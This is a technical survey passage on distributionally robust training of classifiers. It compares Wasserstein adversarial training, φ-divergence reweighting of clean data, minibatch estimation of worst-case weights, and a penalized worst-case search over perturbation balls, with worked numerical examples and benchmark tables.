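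All the models had at least 99% clean accuracy. The new method made the fewest errors under PGD attacks, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any pixel. When λ was halved, the inner problem stopped being concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less apparent.

In another comparison, the baselines trained against changes limited per pixel, as is usual for images. At a larger training budget, the method of Sinha and colleagues did better than the baselines on clean images and against imperceptible changes, but worse against large ones. They also used reinforcement learning to train controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. With a heavier pole than the one used in training, the robust controller lasted 334 steps and the ordinary one lasted 150.

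Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods. The abstract's claim of robustness at "little computational or statistical cost" refers to the rate of convergence, meaning that the number of updates need not grow much. Each update still contains a multi-step search, and although concavity makes the result of that search reliable, the search still takes a lot of computation.

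Later tests by Staib and Jegelka, also on MNIST, were less favourable. Their method trains against a 2-Wasserstein ball. It gives each image its own perturbation budget, can move budget between images in a batch, and can run with a single gradient step. The single-step version was competitive with the multi-step method of Sinha and colleagues, and a multi-step version did better, but ordinary multi-step adversarial training did best. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that their model had somewhat higher loss under pointwise attacks as a trade-off for resisting a stronger adversary.

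### Learning the price of transport

As with the KL penalty, a fixed λ doesn't keep the budget fixed when the losses change. In the three-point example, λ = 1 uses a budget of 0.25 when the loss has no spike. Adding the spike makes all three points move to it at the same λ, and the budget used rises to 2.49, about ten times as much.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, therefore adjust λ during training. After each batch, they lower λ if the average transport cost of the adversarial examples is below the budget and raise it if the cost is above. Their approach, unified distributional robustness (UDR), has three special cases when moves beyond the limit have infinite transport cost: PGD training, TRADES and MART, which puts more weight on images the model classifies with low confidence.

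In practice, UDR uses a softer cost function that rises steeply beyond the limit but stays finite. The attack takes ordinary gradient steps and the cost function pulls the image back, so some adversarial examples may end up outside the usual region. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy, standard (%) | Clean accuracy, UDR (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, standard (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, UDR (%) |
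| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 86.4 | 86.4 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 49.1 |

UDR improved robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, less than the six points that weight averaging added to PGD training in *FastAT Benchmark*. It saves no computation, because it still runs a multi-step attack on every batch. Bui and colleagues also tried the fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues, but it "did not seem to obtain reasonable performance".

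UDR appeared to help much more in one MNIST test, which used PGD. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training, TRADES had an accuracy of 0.6% and its UDR version 94.5%. The soft limit may explain part of this gap, because it exposes the model to larger changes during training. Under AutoAttack, UDR raised the accuracy of TRADES on MNIST only from 90.9% to 92.2%, so the larger gap needs confirmation with a stronger attack than PGD.

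### A first-order shortcut

For small enough changes, a straight line approximates the loss well, and the worst distribution has a simple formula. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use it to avoid the dual altogether. They approximate the worst expected loss over a ball of radius ρ by

average loss + ρ × Υ,

where the sensitivity Υ summarizes the sizes of the loss gradients across the data.

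Suppose an attacker may change every colour value of an image by up to s. The best first-order change moves each value by s in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by s times g, the sum of the absolute gradients. In an ∞-Wasserstein ball, every image gets s = ρ, so Υ is the average of g. In a 2-Wasserstein ball, s can vary between images as long as its root-mean-square stays within ρ. The attacker does best by making s proportional to g, and Υ is then the root-mean-square of g.

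For two images with g equal to 1 and 7, the ∞-Wasserstein adversary changes each by ρ and raises the average loss by 4ρ. The 2-Wasserstein adversary changes the first by 0.2ρ and the second by 1.4ρ, which raises the average loss by 5ρ.

Computing all this takes one forward and backward pass over the data. For an ∞-Wasserstein ball, a single step of the resulting attack is FGSM, and repeating the step while projecting back onto the ball gives PGD. For a 2-Wasserstein ball, the same method gives a new attack that divides its perturbation budget unevenly across examples.

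Bai and colleagues ran the new attack on robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. With a radius of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which treats each image separately, and 45.46% under the 2-Wasserstein attack. This lower accuracy required a loss that is flat on images the model already misclassifies, so that the attack did not perturb them further. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 61.32%, higher than under AutoAttack, even though the 2-Wasserstein adversary has more options.

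The approximation also gives quick estimates of a lower and an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Computing them took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds per batch of 100 images, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds. The lower bound is valid only in the limit of small changes. At 8/255, it exceeded the measured robust accuracy of some networks, so it can't safely replace an attack at that size.

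Bai and colleagues also use the sensitivity to relate test data to the population, through a bound on how far a random sample lies from the distribution it came from. The bound is proportional to N^(−1/n) for N samples with n values each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this factor is about 0.996 for 50,000 images, compared with 1 for a single image. The argument is valid, but with so many dimensions it gives almost no information about how well robustness carries over to new images.

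### Fine-tuning against a 2-Wasserstein ball

The 2023 paper proposed training methods based on the sensitivity but did not test them. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) tested one as a way to fine-tune networks that are already robust. The method uses the TRADES loss, but the attack works within a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 8/255.

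The main difficulty is that the budget applies to the whole dataset, while training uses one batch at a time. Before each update, the method estimates Υ on a random tenth of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget proportional to the batch's sensitivity and runs a 20-step attack within that budget. A batch of easily attacked images therefore gets a larger budget than a batch of robust ones.

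The fine-tuning used five networks from RobustBench, 40,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 20 epochs. The table gives accuracy before and after, under 20-step attacks.

| Original training | Clean (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | 2-Wasserstein attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Original images only, 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
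| Extra real images, 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Every network became more accurate under the 2-Wasserstein attack and less accurate on clean images. Accuracy under the pointwise attack rose only for the two networks that had been trained without extra data. It fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, probably because fine-tuning on the original images undid some of the benefit of the larger datasets.

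Fine-tuning takes only 20 epochs, but each update takes more computation than a TRADES update. The attack takes 20 passes, estimating Υ on 4,000 images takes about eight more at a batch size of 512, and the update itself takes one, for a total of about 29. Ten-step TRADES needs about 12. By this count, fine-tuning the 2019 TRADES network took more than a third as much computation as its original 100 epochs. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a finished model with less computation than retraining it from scratch.

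The pointwise figures would be lower under AutoAttack. The 2019 TRADES network scores 57.05% in this table and 53.08% on RobustBench. The table also shows the best of several settings for each network, and a poor setting can greatly reduce accuracy. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of the network pretrained for 200 epochs, a learning rate ten times higher cut its clean accuracy from 86.27% to 57.68%. A fairer baseline would be 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES, which might also have raised the pointwise accuracy of the first two networks.

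### When a lower worst-case loss means more errors

Even solving the inner problem exactly wouldn't guarantee the most robust classifier, because all these methods train on a surrogate such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, which gives no useful gradients. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* when a lower worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball implies a lower worst-case error rate over the same ball.

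They proved that the two always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Such a loss has the same value for all correct predictions with a given label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, because it keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

A classifier with a lower worst-case loss can have a much higher robust error. A ten-class classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.12 and each of the others about 0.098, for every input, is always right but has a cross-entropy of 2.12. Another that always gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51 is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Attacks don't change these results because the predictions don't depend on the exact input. Le and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy and several other common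 losses, at any positive radius and any order p, there are data and a pair of classifiers for which the one with the lower worst-case loss has a robust error near 100% and the other has a robust error of zero.

These constructions use hand-picked data and classifiers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared one trained network with eight others. At p = 1, 2 and ∞, at least one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network. The case p = ∞ is adversarial training, so the mismatch affects the standard method too. An objective that needs less compute can therefore be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the worst-case cross-entropy accurately, and measured robust accuracy is the better test of its usefulness.

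Le and colleagues also designed an attack that targets errors directly. It finds the nearest misclassified input to each image, then computes how much probability to move there. Ho-Nguyen and Wright had shown that this second step is a fractional knapsack problem, in which the adversary uses its budget on the nearest errors first. Suppose half the images lie at a distance of 0.5ρ from an error and the other half at 2ρ. A pointwise attack with limit ρ causes errors on 50% of the data. A 1-Wasserstein adversary with the same radius uses a quarter of its budget on the near half and the rest to cause errors on another 37.5% of the data, for a total of 87.5%.

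The new attack is much stronger than the first-order attack from the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a 2-Wasserstein radius of 8/255, the new attack reduced accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 46.71% for the first-order attack, in about the same time. The fine-tuning results in the table above used a 20-step version of the first-order attack for both training and testing. Those networks' true 2-Wasserstein accuracies are therefore probably well below the reported ones, and some of the improvement may come from learning to resist that particular attack.

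## Reweighting the clean data with a φ-divergence ball

Training with a KL or χ² ball around the clean data avoids the search for perturbed inputs that takes most of the computation in adversarial and Wasserstein training. A short formula gives the worst-case weights on the training examples from their losses in the forward pass, so an update takes about one pass, as in ordinary training.

### Replacing the weights with one number

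Suppose n training examples have losses ℓᵢ and start with equal weights of 1/n. The adversary picks new weights pᵢ to maximize the expected loss minus η times the divergence. In terms of the ratios rᵢ = npᵢ, which must be non-negative and average 1, the problem is to

maximize the average of rᵢℓᵢ − ηφ(rᵢ).

Only the condition on the average ties the ratios together. To remove it, take any number μ and add μ × (1 − the average of rᵢ), which is zero for every allowed choice. The quantity to maximize becomes

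μ + the average of [rᵢ(ℓᵢ − μ) − ηφ(rᵢ)].

Now drop the condition and maximize each bracket separately. The result is a function of ℓᵢ − μ called the convex conjugate of ηφ:

(ηφ)*(s) = the maximum over r ≥ 0 of rs − ηφ(r).

Dropping a condition can only raise the maximum, so every μ gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. Because φ is convex, the best μ closes the gap, and the penalized worst case equals

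inf over μ of μ + E[(ηφ)*(ℓ − μ)].

However large the dataset, this dual form has a single unknown besides the model's parameters.

For the KL divergence, the bracket is largest at r = exp(s/η), and the conjugate is η(exp(s/η) − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives μ = η log E[exp(ℓ/η)]. The whole expression then equals μ, so the dual is the log-mean-exp objective. The worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/η), and the objective's gradient is the average of the examples' gradients under those weights. If one example's loss is η higher than another's, its weight is e ≈ 2.7 times as large.

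With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the objective and weights are:

| η | Weights | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.90 (the average) |
| 10 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.72 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 1.89 |

At η = 0.1, almost all the weight is on the largest loss. The objective is 0.11 below 2.0 because concentrating the weight on one example out of three incurs a penalty of η log 3. At η = 1, μ = 1 and μ = 1.5 both give a bound of 1.26, slightly above the minimum of 1.23.

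A hard ball of radius δ adds a term ηδ to the dual and makes η a second unknown to minimize over. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning*, explain that running gradient descent on η directly is risky because the dual divides by η, so training becomes unstable as η approaches zero. For the KL divergence, they find η by bisection instead. In the example with δ = 0.1, η = 2 gives weights with a divergence of 0.085, which is too small, and η = 1 gives 0.315, which is too large. Bisection between these values gives η ≈ 1.84 and an expected loss of 1.26. It uses only the losses, so it takes very little time compared with a pass through a network.

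### The χ² ball as a variance penalty

For the χ²-divergence, with φ(t) = (t − 1)², the conjugate is s + s²/(4η) as long as s is at least −2η. The best μ is then the average loss, and the dual becomes

average loss + (variance of the losses)/(4η).

The three losses have a variance of 0.62, so η = 1 gives 0.9 + 0.155 = 1.055.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the matching formula for a ball in a few lines. Write each new weight as 1/n + uᵢ, where the uᵢ add up to zero. The expected loss is then the average loss plus the sum of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − average loss). A χ² ball of radius δ limits the sum of the uᵢ² to δ/n, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the worst expected loss is at most

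average loss + √(δ × variance of the losses).

The adversary reaches this value by making uᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ minus the average loss. With δ = 0.25, the weights in the example are 0.185, 0.249 and 0.566, and the expected loss is 1.29. The formula is exact only while none of the required weights is negative, which in this example holds up to δ ≈ 1.27. For larger δ, it gives a higher expected loss than the adversary can reach.

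Adding the variance penalty directly to the average loss generally makes the objective nonconvex, even when the loss is convex. It can also reward a model for doing worse on an easy example, because that reduces the variance. The ball avoids both problems, because its weights are never negative and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

Duchi and Namkoong use the ball to guard against sampling error rather than attacks. Its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the ball disappears as data accumulate. In their classification experiments, the method improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

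### Estimating the worst case from a minibatch

The worst weights depend on the losses of all the training examples, but an update uses only a batch. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that computing the worst weights within each batch gives an estimate of the full objective that is biased downwards. The full objective uses one value of μ for all the data, and minimising over μ separately for each batch can only lower the average.

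For the three losses with η = 1, the full objective is 1.23. If each batch holds a single example, the log-mean-exp equals that example's loss, and the average over batches is 0.9, as in ordinary training. Batches of two, drawn at random with replacement, average 1.04. The weights in each batch add to 1, so a batch of easy examples counts as much as a batch of hard ones.

Levy and colleagues bound the bias for losses in a fixed range. With n examples per batch, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a χ² penalty and roughly 1/√n for a χ² ball. They also study conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, where the adversary may multiply an example's weight by at most 1/α. The bias there is at most proportional to 1/√(αn), so guarding against the worst 1% takes about ten times the batch size needed for the worst 10%.

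Another method matches a large batch with far fewer examples on average. Each update starts from a small batch and adds a correction from a larger one of random size. The correction is the difference between the larger batch's gradient and the average gradient of its two halves, scaled up to compensate for how rarely that size occurs. With a starting batch of 10 examples, matching a batch of 1,280 takes 80 examples per update on average.

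The simpler method worked better in practice when Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. The bias was negligible with batches as small as 10, while the random corrections made the gradients noisier and training less efficient. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than computing the worst weights over the full dataset at every step, a saving over earlier DRO methods but not over ordinary training. Ghosh and colleagues instead reduce the bias by starting with a small random subset and repeatedly enlarging it by a constant factor until it covers the dataset.

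Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, found that small batches matter more for the KL penalty. If μ is kept as a variable, the KL dual is a plain average over examples, so training θ and μ together on minibatches gives unbiased gradients. However, the exponential can overflow. With η = 0.01, a loss 0.89 above μ makes it exceed the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent.

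They therefore change the divergence so that no example can count more than 1/κ times its original weight, for a small number κ. Up to a constant, the dual becomes the average of

μ + (η/κ) log(1 + κ exp((ℓ − μ)/η)).

This is close to the KL version for losses well below the cap, but it grows linearly instead of exponentially for very large losses. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to κ and doesn't depend on the batch size.

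Gladin and colleagues tested the change on a linear model of California house prices, with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. It performed about as well as the batch-weight method for batches of 1,000 and usually better for smaller ones. κ = 0.001 worked best, because a larger κ left a visible error and a smaller one slowed training. The better results on smaller batches are compatible with the negligible bias that Levy and colleagues measured, because squared errors on house prices have no upper limit. Exponential weights depend heavily on a few very large losses, which a small batch usually misses.

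Another approach changes which examples enter the batch. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, store the most recent loss of every training example and draw each batch with probabilities proportional to exp(loss/η). They train the model with ordinary gradient steps on these batches. The gradient would be unbiased if the stored losses were up to date. In practice they are somewhat stale, so an optional correction rescales each example by the change in its loss, within limits. The method requires storing one extra number per training example and calculating the probabilities once per update.

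### Results with deep networks

In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why exact KL weights are poorly suited to neural networks. A small η produces enormous exponentials. Early in training, the exact weights react immediately to high losses, which may only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet. Later, they can make the network overfit to outliers.

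Their optimizer, ALSO, changes the weights gradually. At each update, it multiplies the previous weights by a factor that grows with the current losses, while a KL penalty pulls them back towards their starting values. It updates the network's parameters with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

ALSO was compared with ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on 14 tabular datasets, with 15 runs for each. Many of these datasets have class imbalance or a shift between training and test data, which should favour DRO. The table compares each method's average score with that of AdamW, a common version of Adam, using equal weights.

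| Method | Datasets where it did better | Same | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALSO | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| FastDRO (Levy and colleagues) | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| RECOVER, which trains on exponentiated losses | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Many of the gaps are small. On delivery times, for example, ALSO had an error of 0.5513 and AdamW 0.5519, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for each. But the overall pattern shows that the plain log-mean-exp objective doesn't automatically improve neural networks, even on data chosen for their uneven quality. How the weights change during training seems to matter as much as the choice of divergence.

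### Worst-case error follows ordinary error

A more basic objection applies to classification, where the goal is to make few errors rather than to achieve a low loss. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove three theorems about φ-divergence balls of fixed radius. Together, the theorems imply that this kind of DRO mostly produces the classifier that suits the original training distribution.

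Their first theorem uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. It shows that the worst-case error over the ball ranks any two classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some more than others. Because φ is convex, uneven weights among the errors would only use up more of the divergence budget. The adversary therefore does best by raising the weight of all errors by one factor and lowering the weight of all correct answers by another.

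The worst-case error then depends only on the ordinary error e. In a KL ball of radius δ, it is the largest e′ for which

e′ log(e′/e) + (1 − e′) log((1 − e′)/(1 − e)) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, the worst-case error over the ball is about 17.3% for a model with 5% ordinary error and about 25.7% for a model with 10%. A larger radius raises both numbers but never changes their order, so selecting the model with the lowest worst-case error also selects the one with the lowest ordinary error.

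The second theorem covers training with a standard surrogate loss for classification, such as cross-entropy. If the model can represent any function and the true training distribution is known, DRO has a solution that predicts the most probable label for each input. This classifier is also the best one for ordinary training.

Suppose 80% of the cases with a certain input have label A and 20% have label B. The model would predict B only if the adversary reweighted these cases until B was the majority. But a model that predicts B has a higher loss on the A cases, and the adversary gives more weight to cases with higher loss. The A cases would then gain weight relative to the B cases and stay in the majority. So DRO can make the model less confident in A, but it can't make the model predict B.

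The third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited models and data, and applies to any model with a single numerical output, including a deep network with two classes. Ordinary training with a steeper loss could converge to any solution that DRO training converges to. The steeper loss has the original slope multiplied by a factor that rises with the loss, and the adversary's weights are such a factor.

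With a KL penalty and η = 1, training on the logistic loss is equivalent to minimizing the average exponential loss. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, so the log-mean-exp objective is the log of the average of 1 + exp(−m). For a badly misclassified example with m = −5, the slope is about 1 in magnitude for the logistic loss and 148 for the exponential loss, so a single mislabelled example can dominate training.

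Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. By the first theorem, it must also have had a higher worst-case error, which it was meant to reduce. On MNIST, for instance, ERM's error of 10.0% corresponds to a worst-case error of about 49.5%, and DRO's error of 11.5% to one of about 52.4%. DRO did have the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, so the optimization had worked, but its benefit didn't carry over to errors.

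Some robust losses do the opposite and give outliers less weight. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, train neural networks by minimizing a divergence between the labels and the predicted probabilities, with a setting that reduces the influence of outliers to guard against corrupted labels. Their method has no ambiguity set or adversary, although papers describe both this approach and reweighting within a φ-divergence ball as robust training with divergences.

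### Why reweighting misses changed inputs

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on every image under attack, but on clean images it is about one point more accurate than the best robust model from 2024. In a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the clean test images, the worst-case error is about 17.7% for the ordinary model and 19.7% for the robust one. By this measure the model with no robustness to attacks is better, which follows directly from the first theorem.

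The same problem affects training with a surrogate loss. Because the objective depends only on losses at clean inputs, two networks that give the same outputs on the training images have the same objective value, even if small perturbations of those images change the predictions of only one network. Reweighting could still improve robustness by accident, through its effect on how the network generalizes, but the objective doesn't reward robustness. In one comparison, run to test a method based on Sinkhorn ambiguity sets, φ-divergence DRO was less accurate under attack than ERM.

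With a fixed KL penalty, the reweighting weakens as the losses fall and has almost no effect once a network fits its training data. With η = 1, examples with losses of 0.001 and 0.01 get weights that differ by less than 1%. A fixed ball can still concentrate weight on the example with the higher loss, but only to reduce a loss that is already close to zero.

Choosing a different φ doesn't solve the problem. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the KL and χ²-divergences rule out new inputs because φ(t) grows faster than any straight line for large t. For total variation, with φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, the penalty for new inputs is finite, so a ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability anywhere.

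On the three points at 0, 1 and 2 with loss x and a spike of 10 near 2.4, this adversary moves a tenth of the probability from 0 to the spike, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 2. If the line extended to 2,000, the adversary would move that probability there instead, for an expected loss of 201. Total variation ignores distance, so the adversary chooses the worst possible input over a slightly changed one. Training would also need a search again, over all inputs rather than only those within ρ of the data.

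More data would help in principle, because the true distribution may give slightly changed images a tiny probability. If the harmful changes have a total probability of one in a billion, raising it to 10% takes a KL divergence of only about 1.75, since the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio. But a dataset would need around a billion examples to include even one of these images. Adding the changed inputs to the reference distribution avoids the need for so much data, as does ARMOR, which moves the inputs before reweighting them.

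### Where reweighting does help

The objections are weaker when the model is trained and evaluated with the same loss. A regression model trained on squared error is usually also evaluated on it, so a lower worst-case loss is what the user wants. Hu and colleagues accept this, but warn that a steeper loss makes regression very sensitive to outliers.

Reweighting can also make more difference when the model is limited. The second theorem assumes a model that can fit every input separately, but a linear classifier has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and the weights affect which trade it makes. The resulting classifier may do better on a particular new population, even if it does no better against the worst distribution in the ball. This is consistent with the gains on rare classes that Duchi and Namkoong found.

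Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups of training examples. The user defines the groups, which might be classes or places of collection. With a KL divergence, the adversary weights each group in proportion to its size times an exponential of its average loss.

A classifier with lower ordinary error then no longer always has lower worst-case error. With two groups of equal size, suppose classifier 1 has an error of 5% on both, while classifier 2 has 0% on one and 8% on the other, for an average of 4%. In a KL ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can raise the weight of one group to about 72%. The worst-case error is then 5.8% for classifier 2 but still 5% for classifier 1, which is more robust despite its higher average error.

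The table shows some of the results with linear classifiers. "Group DRO" is the restricted version, and the last three columns give the error after the adversary reweights the groups in the test data.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error: ERM (%) | DRO (%) | Group DRO (%) | Worst-case group error: ERM (%) | DRO (%) | Group DRO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
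| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Satimage, sub-categories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |

Group DRO had a lower worst-case group error than ERM in 11 of 12 tests. The two were practically equal in the other, Satimage with classes as groups. The gains usually came with a higher ordinary error, sometimes by several points. Since the tests used the same groups and radius as the training, these results only show that the method protects against a shift the user has anticipated.

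Weighting individual examples can have a similar effect when one group is much harder than the rest. Feoktistov and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and removed most of the training images from one of them, but tested on balanced data. A network tends to have higher losses on the rare class, so giving high-loss examples more weight also favours that class. ALSO did best of the methods they compared, and its lead was clearest when one class was at least 30 times as large as the other. Fidon and colleagues' sampling method made tumour segmentation in brain scans more consistent across patients, reducing the interquartile range of the scores by 2% for two of the tumour regions.

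Groups have to reflect a real difference in the data, and Feoktistov and colleagues expect no gain from arbitrary ones. They also tried using attack types as groups, training a small network on MNIST against several image transformations and FGSM and choosing the attack for each update according to the learned weights. ALSO again had the highest average accuracy. The weights only determine which attack to train on, so each FGSM update still requires computing the attack.

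## Adding a φ-divergence penalty to the worst-case search: the objective

Reweighting clean data misses adversarial examples because the reference distribution contains only clean inputs. Wang and colleagues include changed inputs in that distribution. They keep adversarial training's hard limit ρ on how far an attacker can move each input, and subtract a φ-divergence penalty that discourages the adversary from putting all the probability on the single worst change. This replaces the search for the worst change with an average over random changes and a minimization over one number per training example.

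The method dates from a 2024 preprint. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Through the Lens of Statistics and Optimization* (2025), includes a chapter with the same title as the preprint. His 2025 CV still lists the paper as a working paper that the team is preparing for *Operations Research*. The paper also won the theoretical track of a workshop's best-paper competition.

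### A penalty on the transport plan

Adversarial training is DRO over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, so the adversary's choice amounts to a transport plan γ, which gives a probability to each pair of a training input x and a changed input x′. The original inputs in the plan must follow the training data, and x′ must lie within ρ of x. Under these two constraints, the penalized adversary's problem is to

maximize over γ the expected loss at x′ minus η times D(γ, γ₀).

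The reference plan γ₀ draws a training input at random and then draws x′ uniformly from the allowed modified versions of that input. If the attacker may change each colour value by up to ρ, x′ is the input with an independent, uniformly random number between −ρ and ρ added to each value. When η = 0, the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary adversarial training.

This reference removes the support limitation inside the ball, because γ₀ gives some probability to every region an attacker can reach. In the running example, a data point lies at 2, an attacker can move it anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, and the loss jumps to 10 between 2.35 and 2.45. The spike fills a tenth of the interval, so moving all the probability into it gives a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, from the uniform distribution.

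Putting all the probability on exactly 2.4 would still give an infinite KL divergence, because a single position has zero probability under a uniform distribution. But the adversary can concentrate the probability on an interval around 2.4 that is as narrow as the penalty makes worthwhile. Making the interval ten times narrower adds 2.30 to the divergence.

In this formulation, every training example keeps its weight of 1/n. The adversary chooses how to distribute each example's probability within that example's ball, but it cannot give a difficult image more weight than an easy one.

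### From a maximum to one number per example

Let Qₓ be the uniform distribution on the ball around x, and let Pₓ be the distribution that the adversary chooses there. Both plans give x the same probability of 1/n, which cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio of the plans at (x, x′) is therefore the ratio of Pₓ to Qₓ at x′, and

D(γ, γ₀) = the average over the training data of D(Pₓ, Qₓ).

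The expected loss is also an average over the training data, so we can solve the problem separately for each example by maximizing the expected loss under Pₓ minus η times D(Pₓ, Qₓ). This requires penalizing the plan, because with a penalty on the final distribution of changed inputs, examples whose balls overlap could not be handled separately.

Each of these smaller problems has the same form as the penalized reweighting of clean data, with a ball of changed inputs in place of the dataset. The same dual form therefore applies. Under mild conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that the penalized worst case equals the average over training examples x of

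inf over μ of μ + E[(ηφ)*(L(x′) − μ)], where x′ is uniform on the ball around x.

As before, (ηφ)* is the convex conjugate of ηφ. This objective needs a separate μ for each training example, whereas reweighting clean data needs only one for the whole dataset. The objective replaces the maximum over the ball with an average, which random sampling can estimate, and a one-dimensional convex minimization over μ.

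The expected loss is linear in the probabilities the adversary assigns, and subtracting a convex penalty from a linear function gives a concave problem. This holds even when the network's loss has many peaks as a function of the input. So the theorem, unlike the convergence guarantee of Sinha and colleagues, doesn't require the loss to be concave in the input or the penalty to be strong enough to make it so.

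The dual also gives the worst-case distribution. At the optimal μ, its density at x′ is the uniform density multiplied by the slope of (ηφ)* at L(x′) − μ. The gradient of the training objective is the average of the network's gradients over the ball, weighted by this density. Each update therefore uses a weighted mixture of all the changed versions of an image in the ball, whereas adversarial training uses only one.

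The objective is at least the average loss over the ball, because the adversary can choose the uniform distribution, which has no penalty. It is at most the largest loss in the ball, because the adversary's expected loss can't be higher than that and the penalty is never negative. So a low value doesn't certify robustness, unlike a low value of the upper bound of Sinha and colleagues. A low objective may only mean that the penalty kept the adversary from concentrating on a small region of high loss.

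### Five choices of φ

Wang and colleagues derive the dual for five choices of φ. In the table, L is the loss at a random point of the ball, M is the largest loss in the ball, and E is the average over the ball.

| Penalty | φ(t) for t ≥ 0 | Objective for one training example | Worst-case density, relative to uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | 0 up to t = 1/α, infinite beyond | average of the worst fraction α of the losses | 1/α on that fraction, 0 elsewhere |
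| Entropic (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | η log E[exp(L/η)] | proportional to exp(L/η) |
| Quadratic | ½(t² − 1) | inf over μ of μ + η/2 + E[max(L − μ, 0)²]/(2η) | max(L − μ, 0)/η |
| Absolute value | \|t − 1\| | E[max(L, M − 2η)] | 1 where L is above M − 2η, 0 below; the rest goes to the maximum |
| Hinge | max(t − 1, 0) | E[max(L, M − η)] | 1 where L is above M − η, 0 below; the rest goes to the maximum |

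The indicator penalty gives the conditional value at risk of the loss over the ball around one input. We can compute it by sorting the sampled losses and averaging the top fraction α, without search or bisection. The adversary gives equal weight to the changes in that fraction and no weight to the others.

The entropic penalty gives the log-mean-exp objective, so every change keeps some weight.

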